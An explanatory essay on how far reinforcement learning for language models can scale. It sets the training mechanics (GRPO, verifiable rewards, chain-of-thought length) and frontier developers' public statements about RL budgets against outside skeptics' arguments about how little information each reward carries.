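# How far reinforcement learning can scale: frontier developers' claims and outside skeptics

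## How reinforcement learning is used to train language models, and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Since 2024 the leading developers of large language models have put growing amounts of computation into RL, starting publicly with OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Leaders at these companies have said that this scaling is at an early stage, while a number of outside analysts and researchers think it is close to its practical limits. The two sides often use the same words to mean different things, so understanding the dispute takes some knowledge of how the training works.

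### Pretraining and the base model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text kept out of the training data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text, and adds that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage that follows.

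Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document but has not been rewarded for finishing tasks. Developers therefore train it further, which is called post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates example answers; training on human preferences; and RL with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a score based on something a program can check, such as whether a final answer is correct or whether code passes a test. Training on human preferences often uses RL too, but the dispute over scaling is mainly about verifiable rewards.

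### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the prompt is a maths problem with a known answer. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Each attempt consists of a chain of thought, which is the model's intermediate reasoning, followed by an answer. A program compares the eight answers with the correct one. Two match and receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0. Each attempt, from the prompt to the reward, is called an episode.

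The algorithm then scores each attempt against the rest of its group. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published the rule it used for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the two successes more probable and those of the six failures less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so the update does not single out the reasoning that led to the right answer. GRPO also limits how much the model gains from a large change in any one update, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. On a similar problem,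 the updated model might succeed three times in eight.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model with reinforcement learning alone. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Fixed rules set the reward by checking whether the answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required format.

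If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Tasks must therefore be ones the model solves on some attempts but not others. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As a model gets stronger, it therefore needs new tasks as well as more computation.

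Developers train models on RL environments, each of which consists of a task, a setting in which the model acts, and a rule for scoring the result. For a maths problem, the setting can be just the prompt. Barber and Denain also describe a code repository with a bug, where the result is scored by whether the tests pass, and a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a grader compares the model's pivot table with a reference solution.

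### Why the chain of thought gets longer

DeepSeek did not reward R1-Zero for writing more, yet its average response length rose steadily during training. DeepSeek attributes this to the model learning to make use of longer responses. Attempts in which the model checks its work, or abandons a failing approach for another, are more likely to reach the right answer, so the update reinforces those habits, which lengthen the responses. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) likewise describes o1 correcting its mistakes, splitting hard steps into simpler ones and changing approach.

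The update rule may also make answers longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) points out that GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all of its tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000, and the model drifts toward long wrong answers. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument about PPO, an older algorithm.

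Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen a model's reasoning, but not always. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses under standard GRPO shrank almost to nothing. Developers can also limit length. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) cut off overlong reasoning during training by inserting a phrase that prompts the model to stop and answer.

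Where chains of thought do grow, they increase two kinds of compute. The first is RL compute, which the developer uses during training and which, like all training compute, is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It rises because each episode contains more tokens to generate and learn from. The second is inference compute, which is used each time the finished model produces an answer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes both as substantial for RL-trained models.

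This makes it hard to tell why a model scores better after RL. It may reason better with the same number of tokens, or it may reason for longer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord separates the two effects. In the case he examines, RL improved scores somewhat at a fixed length, but much more of the gain came from enabling the model to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer.

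### What a log-linear curve is

Both sides describe the results of scaling as log-linear, which means that performance rises by about the same amount each time the input is multiplied by the same factor. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), gives an illustration. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. As a formula:

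score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(cost ÷ $1 million)

These points form a straight line on a chart whose horizontal axis multiplies by ten at each mark, so progress looks steady. But going from 20% to 40% costs an extra $9 million, or $450,000 per percentage point, while going from 40% to 60% costs an extra $90 million, or $4.5 million per point. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that, for this reason, such charts make the trend look better than it is. It also notes that their correct technical name is "linear-log", though "log-linear" has become the usual term in the debate.

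The line cannot keep rising forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of a test. It is usually the middle of an S-shaped curve, which flattens at both ends.

Better methods can also move the line. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of an improvement that doubles the value of each unit of compute, so that reaching 40% costs $5 million and reaching 60% costs $50 million. Each further 20 points still multiplies the cost by ten, and that ratio changes only if the line becomes steeper. If a new method gained 40 points from each tenfold increase in spending, a 20-point gain would take only about 3.2 times the money.

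### What "early" can mean

When a developer says that RL scaling is early, they may mean that little money has been spent on it so far. Amodei used the word this way in January 2025, when every company was spending little on the RL stage and going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for very large gains. RL spending is usually compared with the cost of pretraining, but outsiders disagree about the ratio even in the best-documented cases. Khatri and colleagues put the RL stage of R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, while Epoch AI, in *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), cites an estimate of about 20% for the closely related R1. RL scaling will no longer be early in this sense once RL budgets catch up with pretraining budgets.

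It can also mean that the performance curve is still rising. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic saw log-linear gains from RL on a wide variety of tasks, not only on maths contests. A curve can keep rising long after RL has become expensive, so this claim can remain true after the one about money no longer is.

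A developer may instead mean that RL has covered few kinds of task. Training began with maths and code, where answers are easy to check. In the same interview, Amodei described a move from maths competitions to code and then to many other tasks. Barber and Denain found fast growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. On this reading, many tasks remain to train on even if more RL on maths brings no further gains.

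Or the methods may be immature. Khatri and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scaling RL "remains more art than science", whereas pretraining had established recipes with predictable results. If so, some future progress would come from getting more out of the same compute.

### Four skeptical claims

The skeptics also differ in their arguments. Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL yields little information per unit of compute. During pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn from. In a task graded only pass or fail, the model may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

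A separate claim is that the returns are shallow, meaning that the log-linear line has a low slope. Ord reads published charts as showing that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the improvement from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. This claim is about measured results and doesn't depend on any particular explanation for them. RL could give little information per episode and still improve a model quickly if that information were unusually useful.

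Some skeptics argue that RL mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. For example, a base model might solve a problem once in 200 attempts, and RL might raise that to once in two. Users would see a large improvement, even though the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model matches the RL-trained model when both get many attempts, RL has mainly made existing abilities more reliable.

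The last claim is that RL teaches skills one by one. Paraphrasing the RL pioneer Richard Sutton, Patel put to Amodei the argument that a system with the core of human learning would not need separate custom-built environments to learn Excel, PowerPoint and a web browser. Ord similarly suspects that RL gives a model great depth in the tasks it trains on but much less breadth than pretraining did.

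### Which claims conflict

Many of these positions are compatible. Ord, for example, holds both that spending on RL is at an early stage and that its returns are shallow. In his account, the first reasoning models delivered their gains cheaply only because RL started from such a small base that even a 10,000-fold increase cost little compared with pretraining. Amodei's essay gives much the same reason for the quick gains of that period.

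In May 2025, a developer looking at the compute budget could have called RL scaling "early" while an analyst looking at the growth rate called it "near the limit", and both could have been right. Epoch AI judged that month that RL compute was still below the scale of the largest training runs, so there was room to grow. But RL compute was growing about tenfold every few months, and at that pace it could catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

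A rising curve is compatible with shallow returns, because performance on a log-linear trend keeps improving while each further gain of the same size takes more compute. The immaturity of the methods is also consistent with a low slope measured on early models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account but suggests that better algorithms and tasks have since made the slope steeper. If RL does teach skills one by one, the many tasks not yet covered leave room for progress, but developers would have to pay for many more environments to cover them.

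Other claims do conflict. Amodei expects training on many kinds of tasks to produce general ability, as pretraining on varied text did, which is incompatible with the view that each skill needs its own environment. Epoch AI holds that RL lets a model do some tasks it previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. This contradicts the strong form of the claim that RL only brings out abilities the model already had. The two sides also disagree about whether the next tenfold increase in RL compute will be worth its price now that the cheap increases are running out.

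## What frontier developers have said about the stage RL scaling has reached

AI companies rarely publish their RL budgets, so outsiders depend heavily on what company leaders and researchers say about them. The date of each statement matters because what was true of the companies' RL spending in January 2025 no longer held for all of them by that summer.

### Budgets grow, January to July 2025

In an essay defending American restrictions on chip exports to China, Amodei wrote that RL scaling was at an early stage. DeepSeek had just released R1, with results similar to those of OpenAI's o1. To explain how a Chinese company could do this if the restrictions were working, Amodei said that RL spending was still "small for all players", so any company with a strong pretrained model could, for a while, add a good reasoning stage cheaply. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass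 quickly, because companies were working to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

Amodei expected this claim about budgets to stop being true, since going from $1 million to $1 billion takes only three tenfold increases. He credited RL with large improvements only in maths, coding competitions and similar reasoning tasks. He did not say how much Anthropic was spending on RL. The only Anthropic cost he disclosed was a few tens of millions of dollars for training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

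In its launch post for o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that large-scale RL followed the same trend as the pretraining of its GPT models, with more compute giving better performance. The company had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still saw clear gains. Continued gains after a tenfold increase suggest there is room left to scale, though OpenAI did not describe RL as being at an early stage.

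That sentence combines more training with longer reasoning, so RL training alone may not explain the higher scores. OpenAI's own conclusion was about reasoning time, that performance keeps improving the longer the models think. OpenAI also said that o3 outperforms o1 at equal latency and cost. This comes closer to isolating the effect of training, but OpenAI did not say how large the advantage was. External experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, but they were comparing finished products, and o3 had also learned to use tools such as web search and Python.

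Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, explained the small RL budgets in a May 2025 interview with Patel. Patel suggested that Anthropic was spending only about $1 million on RL, against hundreds of millions on the base model. Amodei had used $1 million as an illustration, without calling it Anthropic's budget, and Douglas neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. Douglas said a company should be sure of its algorithm before paying for a very large run, and compared this to a space mission, where a ship that launches later with better technology travels faster than one that leaves now. RL can also be done gradually, he said, because developers can keep adding abilities to a base model, while a mistake halfway through pretraining can spoil the whole run. He expected RL budgets to grow soon because "everyone else is scaling up RL right now".

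Douglas said that spending was low and the methods were immature, and he argued that RL could go much further. DeepMind's Go and chess programs had learned from reward alone to play beyond human level, so he saw nothing in the algorithm that would stop RL from giving a language model new knowledge, provided the reward was clean and the developer used enough compute. He acknowledged that RL had conclusively produced expert performance only in maths and competitive programming. He predicted that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would be able to do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work.

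In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis also wrote that AI companies were generally spending little on RL, especially compared with pretraining.

A month later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a much larger effort in *Grok 4* (2025), its launch post of 9 July. The post describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The run used more than ten times as much compute as before, and performance improved smoothly. xAI also reported making its training six times as compute-efficient and collecting checkable training data from many fields beyond maths and code. It promised to keep scaling RL to "unprecedented levels". If "pretraining scale" means that RL compute matched pretraining compute, xAI had moved beyond small RL budgets within six months of Amodei's essay.

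Reports differ on the baseline for the tenfold figure. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with the RL compute of Grok 3. According to the trade publication R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba spoke of ten times more RL compute than any rival model. Musk said Grok 4 had 100 times more training than Grok 2, a figure that also includes the growth in pretraining between Grok 2 and Grok 3.

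### Rising curves and new kinds of task, October 2025 to mid-2026

By October 2025 OpenAI was presenting RL as an established part of training. Jerry Tworek, its vice president of research, explained to the podcaster Matt Turck why pretraining and RL are both essential, and likened GPT-5 to a version 3.1 of o3 (Turck, 2025, *How GPT-5 Thinks*). The comparison makes GPT-5 a modest step along the same line of development, but it doesn't show how much more RL compute the model used.

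Amodei returned to the subject in February 2026, when Patel told him that RL had no publicly known scaling law, whereas outsiders had been able to see pretraining loss improve over many orders of magnitude of compute. Amodei replied that Anthropic was seeing the same scaling in RL as it had in pretraining. He cited other companies' published results for maths contests. He relied on what Anthropic had seen internally for the wider range of tasks, and gave no figures.

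He connected this to a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 and calls the "Big Blob of Compute", which holds that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic factors, among them raw compute, broad data and an objective that can keep scaling. Predicting text and reaching a goal set by a reward are both such objectives, so on this view their similar response to compute is unsurprising.

However, "the same scaling" is imprecise. The pretraining trends Patel had in mind relate compute to loss, while the RL results Amodei cited relate training time to scores on contests such as the AIME, a mathematics competition. The two kinds of curve can have the same shape but very different slopes.

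The interview's title, "We are near the end of the exponential", refers to Amodei's view that AI was close to becoming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", not to scaling running out. He said pretraining was still bringing gains too. He expected AI to handle coding from start to finish within one or two years, but had a little doubt about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

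Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed those harder tasks in a podcast interview in about March 2026. Asked about medicine, law and finance, he reported "very encouraging signs" for scaling RL in more general domains (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, edited transcript). He compared these fields to very long tasks. A maths problem that takes a year has a clear measure of success at the end, but it is unclear what to do on the first day. Progress in both cases depends on teaching models to evaluate partial work.

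Pachocki said that scaling pretraining and RL had so far brought the most progress toward models that keep learning. He said OpenAI set aside a large share of its compute for the methods that scale best, but he did not say how much of it went to RL. He also said models would come to handle longer tasks even if OpenAI were not scaling RL meaningfully, because pretraining makes them more consistent.

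Another OpenAI researcher, Yann Dubois, gave an interview after the release of GPT-5.5 in 2026. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* introduces it as partly about why RL is moving from maths and coding competitions into "messy, real-world work". By this point the case for further RL scaling rested on rising curves and new kinds of task, and no longer on RL budgets being small.

### Pretraining returns to the foreground, late 2026

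In September 2026, three researchers from outside the largest companies discussed with Patel why RL had worked better than the industry had expected a year earlier (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). They were John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese-language account of the discussion, reports two points from Millidge that bear on the developers' claims.

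Millidge said that mid-training already takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state after RL. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model learns from large amounts of synthetic reasoning text. If he is right, some of the progress that outsiders attribute to RL compute comes from this earlier stage. He also said that continued training on one base model eventually stops producing gains, which is why companies go back and train new ones. If so, RL can be near its limit on one base model and still have plenty of room on the next.

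Pachocki (2026) went further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay published on 22 November. He wrote that the various methods used to build AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He called progress in this kind of training key to understanding advances in AI and published OpenAI's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), researchers at the evaluation organization METR, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

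Pachocki describes methods other than pretraining mainly as ways to use what pretraining has produced, whereas Douglas, in May 2025, treated RL as a possible source of new knowledge, given enough compute. Both views could be right. Douglas regarded training compute as a decent proxy for how much new ability the training adds, so on his view a small RL stage would add little. Pachocki wrote "mostly", which allows for the possibility that RL adds something of its own.

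In the essay, Pachocki was proposing pretraining loss as a shared measure for limiting the pace of AI development, so he had reason to stress what it captures. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the data but objects that loss covers only pretraining and therefore misses "at least half the picture". He also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while.

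Anthropic's reply gave RL a larger role. On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and listed drawbacks of using loss as a limit. He wrote that the RL stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarizes one of Anthropic's concerns, that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of RL. That concern makes sense only if Anthropic believes RL can produce further gains.

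OpenAI's emphasis has therefore moved back toward pretraining, while Anthropic presents both stages as sources of progress. Neither position means giving up on RL. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems. In the same article, it described AI companies as "laser focused" on scaling RL compute. Better pretraining gives RL a stronger model to start from, so developers can scale both together.

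### How well the statements hold up

Amodei's claim about small RL budgets is the best supported. DeepSeek put the training cost of V3, the base model for R1, at about $6 million. If cost is proportional to compute, the published estimates of RL's share of compute (3.75% to about 20%) imply that the RL stage cost roughly $0.2 million to $1.2 million, close to the range in Amodei's example. SemiAnalysis reached the same general conclusion about the industry five months later.

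The claim may have been truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), compared the two companies' progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score computed from many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that the later change happened because Anthropic had begun using large-scale RL. Others attribute it to coding agents speeding up the company's research, and the index alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

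OpenAI's claim that RL still brought clear gains after a tenfold increase has held up too. SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models, from o1 through the GPT-5 series, to post-training and RL on a single base model, GPT-4o. Mowshowitz similarly reads the losses OpenAI later released as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. This is good evidence that the combination of RL, longer reasoning and other post-training worked, but it does not isolate the return on RL compute.

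The numbers developers released are mostly multiples of an unknown starting amount. OpenAI did not say in its post what its extra order of magnitude was measured from, though Douglas took it to be o1. If o1's RL stage used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase would have taken o3 to 10%, leaving room for another tenfold increase before RL matched pretraining. If o1 started at 10%, o3's RL compute would already have matched pretraining. OpenAI's statement is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't establish whether RL was still early in the budget sense.

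xAI's figures have a similar problem. Its wording suggests that the tenfold increase refers to raw compute. If the sixfold efficiency gain came on top of that, the run was worth about 60 times the earlier one, and xAI needed a much larger effective increase to get its smooth gains than the headline figure implies. If the tenfold figure already included the efficiency gain, raw compute grew by only about 1.7 times. The post's chart of accuracy against compute doesn't help, because its horizontal axis is labelled only "Compute".

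xAI reported a score of 15.9% for Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, nearly double that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But outsiders could test the finished model too, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The article also says some suspected that Grok 4 lacked rivals' algorithmic improvements. Ba's comparison with rival models is harder to believe because xAI's competitors had not published the RL compute figures needed to make it.

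Douglas's forecast about software agents was the easiest to check, and it came true. In March 2026 Pachocki said OpenAI was using Codex, its coding agent, for most of its programming, and that models able to work alone for a couple of days were not far off. But the forecast was only about what agents would do, so its success doesn't show how much RL contributed. OpenAI's pretraining had also begun to improve again before Douglas's deadline, starting with GPT-5.3.

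Secondhand accounts have also made it less clear what developers said, as with Patel's $1 million figure. Transformer quotes Douglas's advice to get the algorithm right before a large run as if it were about pretraining, but he was answering a question about RL.

Other statements are too vague to test. Pachocki reported "encouraging signs" but named no task or score. Amodei was more specific, reporting log-linear gains on many kinds of task, but he did not give the slope, so outsiders cannot tell how much more training further gains would require.

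## How much a model can learn from each reward

Developers have published little about the slope of their RL curves, so some outsiders have tried to work out from theory how much a model can learn from RL. The best-known attempt, Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that switching from pretraining to RL cuts the information a model can gain per unit of compute by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

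### Counting the bits

Information theory measures an event by how surprising it is. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit and an event with a 1% chance carries about 6.6 bits. Suppose a model has probability p of passing a task. A pass carries −log₂ p bits and a fail carries −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information in a pass-or-fail reward, which is the most a model can learn from it:

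H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward carries the most information, 1 bit on average, when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits but a fail carries only about 0.015, so the average is 0.08 bits. The average is the same at a pass rate of 99%.

The model has to write a whole attempt to get each reward. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as the rough length of an attempt in the period of o1, since DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses 1 million tokens. At a 50% pass rate, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token from the shorter attempts and 0.000001 from the longer ones.

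In pretraining, picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the ceiling for a model that knows nothing. A partly trained model can already guess much of the text, and Ord puts the information left at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. John Schulman's analysis in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) uses a lower figure of about 1 bit. The ratio between pretraining and RL depends on which of these figures one assumes:

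| Episode length (tokens) | Pass rate | Most bits per token in RL | Ratio if pretraining gives 3 bits per token | Ratio if it gives 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.001 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.000008 | 370,000 | 120,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Ord's upper figure of 1,000,000 matches the million-token episodes to the nearest power of ten. He does not show how he calculated the lower figure, but it is consistent with episodes of one thousand to a few thousand tokens, and he notes that RL training began with shorter attempts.

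Ord checks his 3-bit estimate against GPT-4, which he assumes has a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token. The check assumes that a model can use all the bits in its parameters, but research that Schulman cites found that networks store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored about 0.2 bits per token. Ord's ratios would shrink 15-fold, but a 10,000-token episode would still offer about 2,000 times less information per token than pretraining, so his main point still holds.

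### Low pass rates

Ord's ratio comes mostly from the length of the episodes. In a late-2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that this was only half of the problem:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Long episodes reduce the number of samples a developer gets for each FLOP. Patel focused on the bits in each sample, which fall when the model rarely succeeds. He imagined an untrained model completing the phrase "The sky is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Supervised training gives it the right word, which is worth about 16.6 bits. Under RL, the model learns only whether its guess was right, and because it almost always guesses wrong, each guess is worth about 0.0002 bits on average. The two methods give the same amount of information at a pass rate of 50%. Above that, RL gives more. At 90%, it gives 0.47 bits, compared with 0.15 for supervised training.

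Patel then assumed that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate requires about the same amount of compute, as scaling laws suggest. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes four such improvements, and the model learns very little from RL during most of them. RL is competitive with supervised training only in a small part of the range, at the end.

Low pass rates also make the updates erratic, because most batches contain no successes and a few contain one that dominates the update. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that Patel had counted the same problem twice, since the entropy formula already accounts for rare successes. Patel agreed and narrowed his point to the difference in size between the two kinds of update.

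Patel's argument is strongest against RL from scratch, but developers start RL on language models after pretraining, which Patel describes, along with longer reasoning, as a way to raise the pass rate. His argument explains why RL needs a strong base model and why it struggles to teach something the base model almost never gets right.

Developers can also choose tasks of the right difficulty. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. *Goldilocks RL* gives the chance of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate and G is the number of attempts. For groups of eight, the chance is 92% at a pass rate of 1% and under 1% at 50%. *GenEnv* (2025) derives that the strength of the update is proportional to p(1 − p), which makes it about 25 times greater at a pass rate of 50% than at 1%. In *SPICE* (2025), one part of the system writes tasks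 for another and receives the highest reward when the solver passes half of them. This rule beat three alternatives on every benchmark in the comparison.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predicted pass rate of 50% may describe a mixture of questions the model always solves and questions it never solves, neither of which teaches it anything. Its method for selecting questions therefore predicts how much the rewards will vary.

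Choosing tasks well can raise the information per episode from 0.08 bits to 1, about a 12-fold gain. It doesn't shorten the episodes, and their length accounts for most of Ord's ratio. It also doesn't help a developer raise reliability from 95% to 99%, because that means training on tasks the model already usually passes.

### One outcome for a whole attempt

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a different complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, where he described RL as "sucking supervision through a straw". If a model tries a maths problem 100 times and gets it right three times, RL makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before it recovered.

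Repetition reduces this problem. A wrong turn usually lowers the chance of success, so over many attempts it appears more often in failures than in successes, and on balance the updates make it less likely. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that the features of an attempt that affect the reward add up over repeated sampling, while unrelated variation cancels out. But averaging over many attempts uses more compute.

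Karpathy said that the methods before RL were much worse, and that RL can find solutions a person might never come up with. He expected the field to need several more algorithmic advances, including a way for a model to review which parts of an attempt went well, as people do.

### How little capacity RL needs

Schulman put the bit count on a firmer footing. In policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, each update is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction is the change in the parameters that would make the attempt more probable, and the algorithm can compute it without seeing the reward. Everything the update reveals about the reward therefore comes through the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, then:

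information per episode ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂ B

With two possible values, the limit is 1 bit, however long the attempt or large the model.

Schulman predicted that if RL delivers so few bits, a model should need very few adjustable parameters to absorb them. He tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. One experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA for that model has 3 million parameters, and training only those worked as well as training all 8 billion in the original model. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

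Morris and colleagues went much further, adjusting only 13 parameters (26 bytes) of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model while training it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. RL raised its score from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached 83% and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

The size of the GSM8K gain depends on the test set-up, since the same model scores 88% before any training in another of the paper's comparisons. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six maths benchmarks, RL with 196 parameters achieved 87% of the improvement from training the whole model. Morris and colleagues also note that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems, which would leave the models less to learn from RL.

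A small update can help because it has little room to memorize the training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* to prove that the gains from RL carry over to new problems. They compressed the update to a 4-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 14,800, and the model kept 84–97% of its performance. The fewer bits an update takes to describe, the stronger the guarantee. In maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the base model. The guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as the training set, and nobody has shown that such compression works on frontier models.

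These experiments support the bit count, since RL does seem to put little information into a model. But on these tasks a little information was enough for most of the gain, which weakens the pessimistic reading of the count.

### What a bit is worth

Ord and Patel both accept that some bits of information are worth more than others. Ord notes that pretraining teaches a model to predict the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board, which hardly anyone needs, but it is nearly always worth knowing whether the model completed its task. Patel adds that the web may contain instructions for a task but not the reasoning a model would need to correct its own mistakes along the way.

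Millidge develops this point into a fuller reply in a blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He accepts the count and even thinks it understates RL's inefficiency, because chips run less efficiently when a model writes text than when it reads it. But he observes that RL often brings strong gains within a few dozen updates, which pretraining never does. He attributes this to the reward concerning exactly what the developer wants, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to the task and acts as noise.

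Millidge reports that training a model on its own successful attempts as ordinary text works worse in practice than RL, even though it gives a signal at every token. If the number of bits were decisive, this training would easily beat RL. He gives no measurements and labels the post speculative, but the weak supervised results in Morris and colleagues' experiment give his claim some support, though that training used solutions from elsewhere rather than the model's own.

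His account also implies that RL can make a precise change to a model that is already close to the desired behaviour, but cannot supply the vast amount of information needed to learn a language. Developers use mid-training to bring the model close enough for RL to produce that behaviour. If he is right, harder tasks will require more mid-training as well as more RL.

### Denser signals

Another reply is to give the model more than one bit per episode, most simply through partial credit. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes several systems in which a language model marks each attempt against a checklist. Adding up ten yes-or-no marks gives 11 possible scores, so the limit under Schulman's formula is about 3.5 bits.

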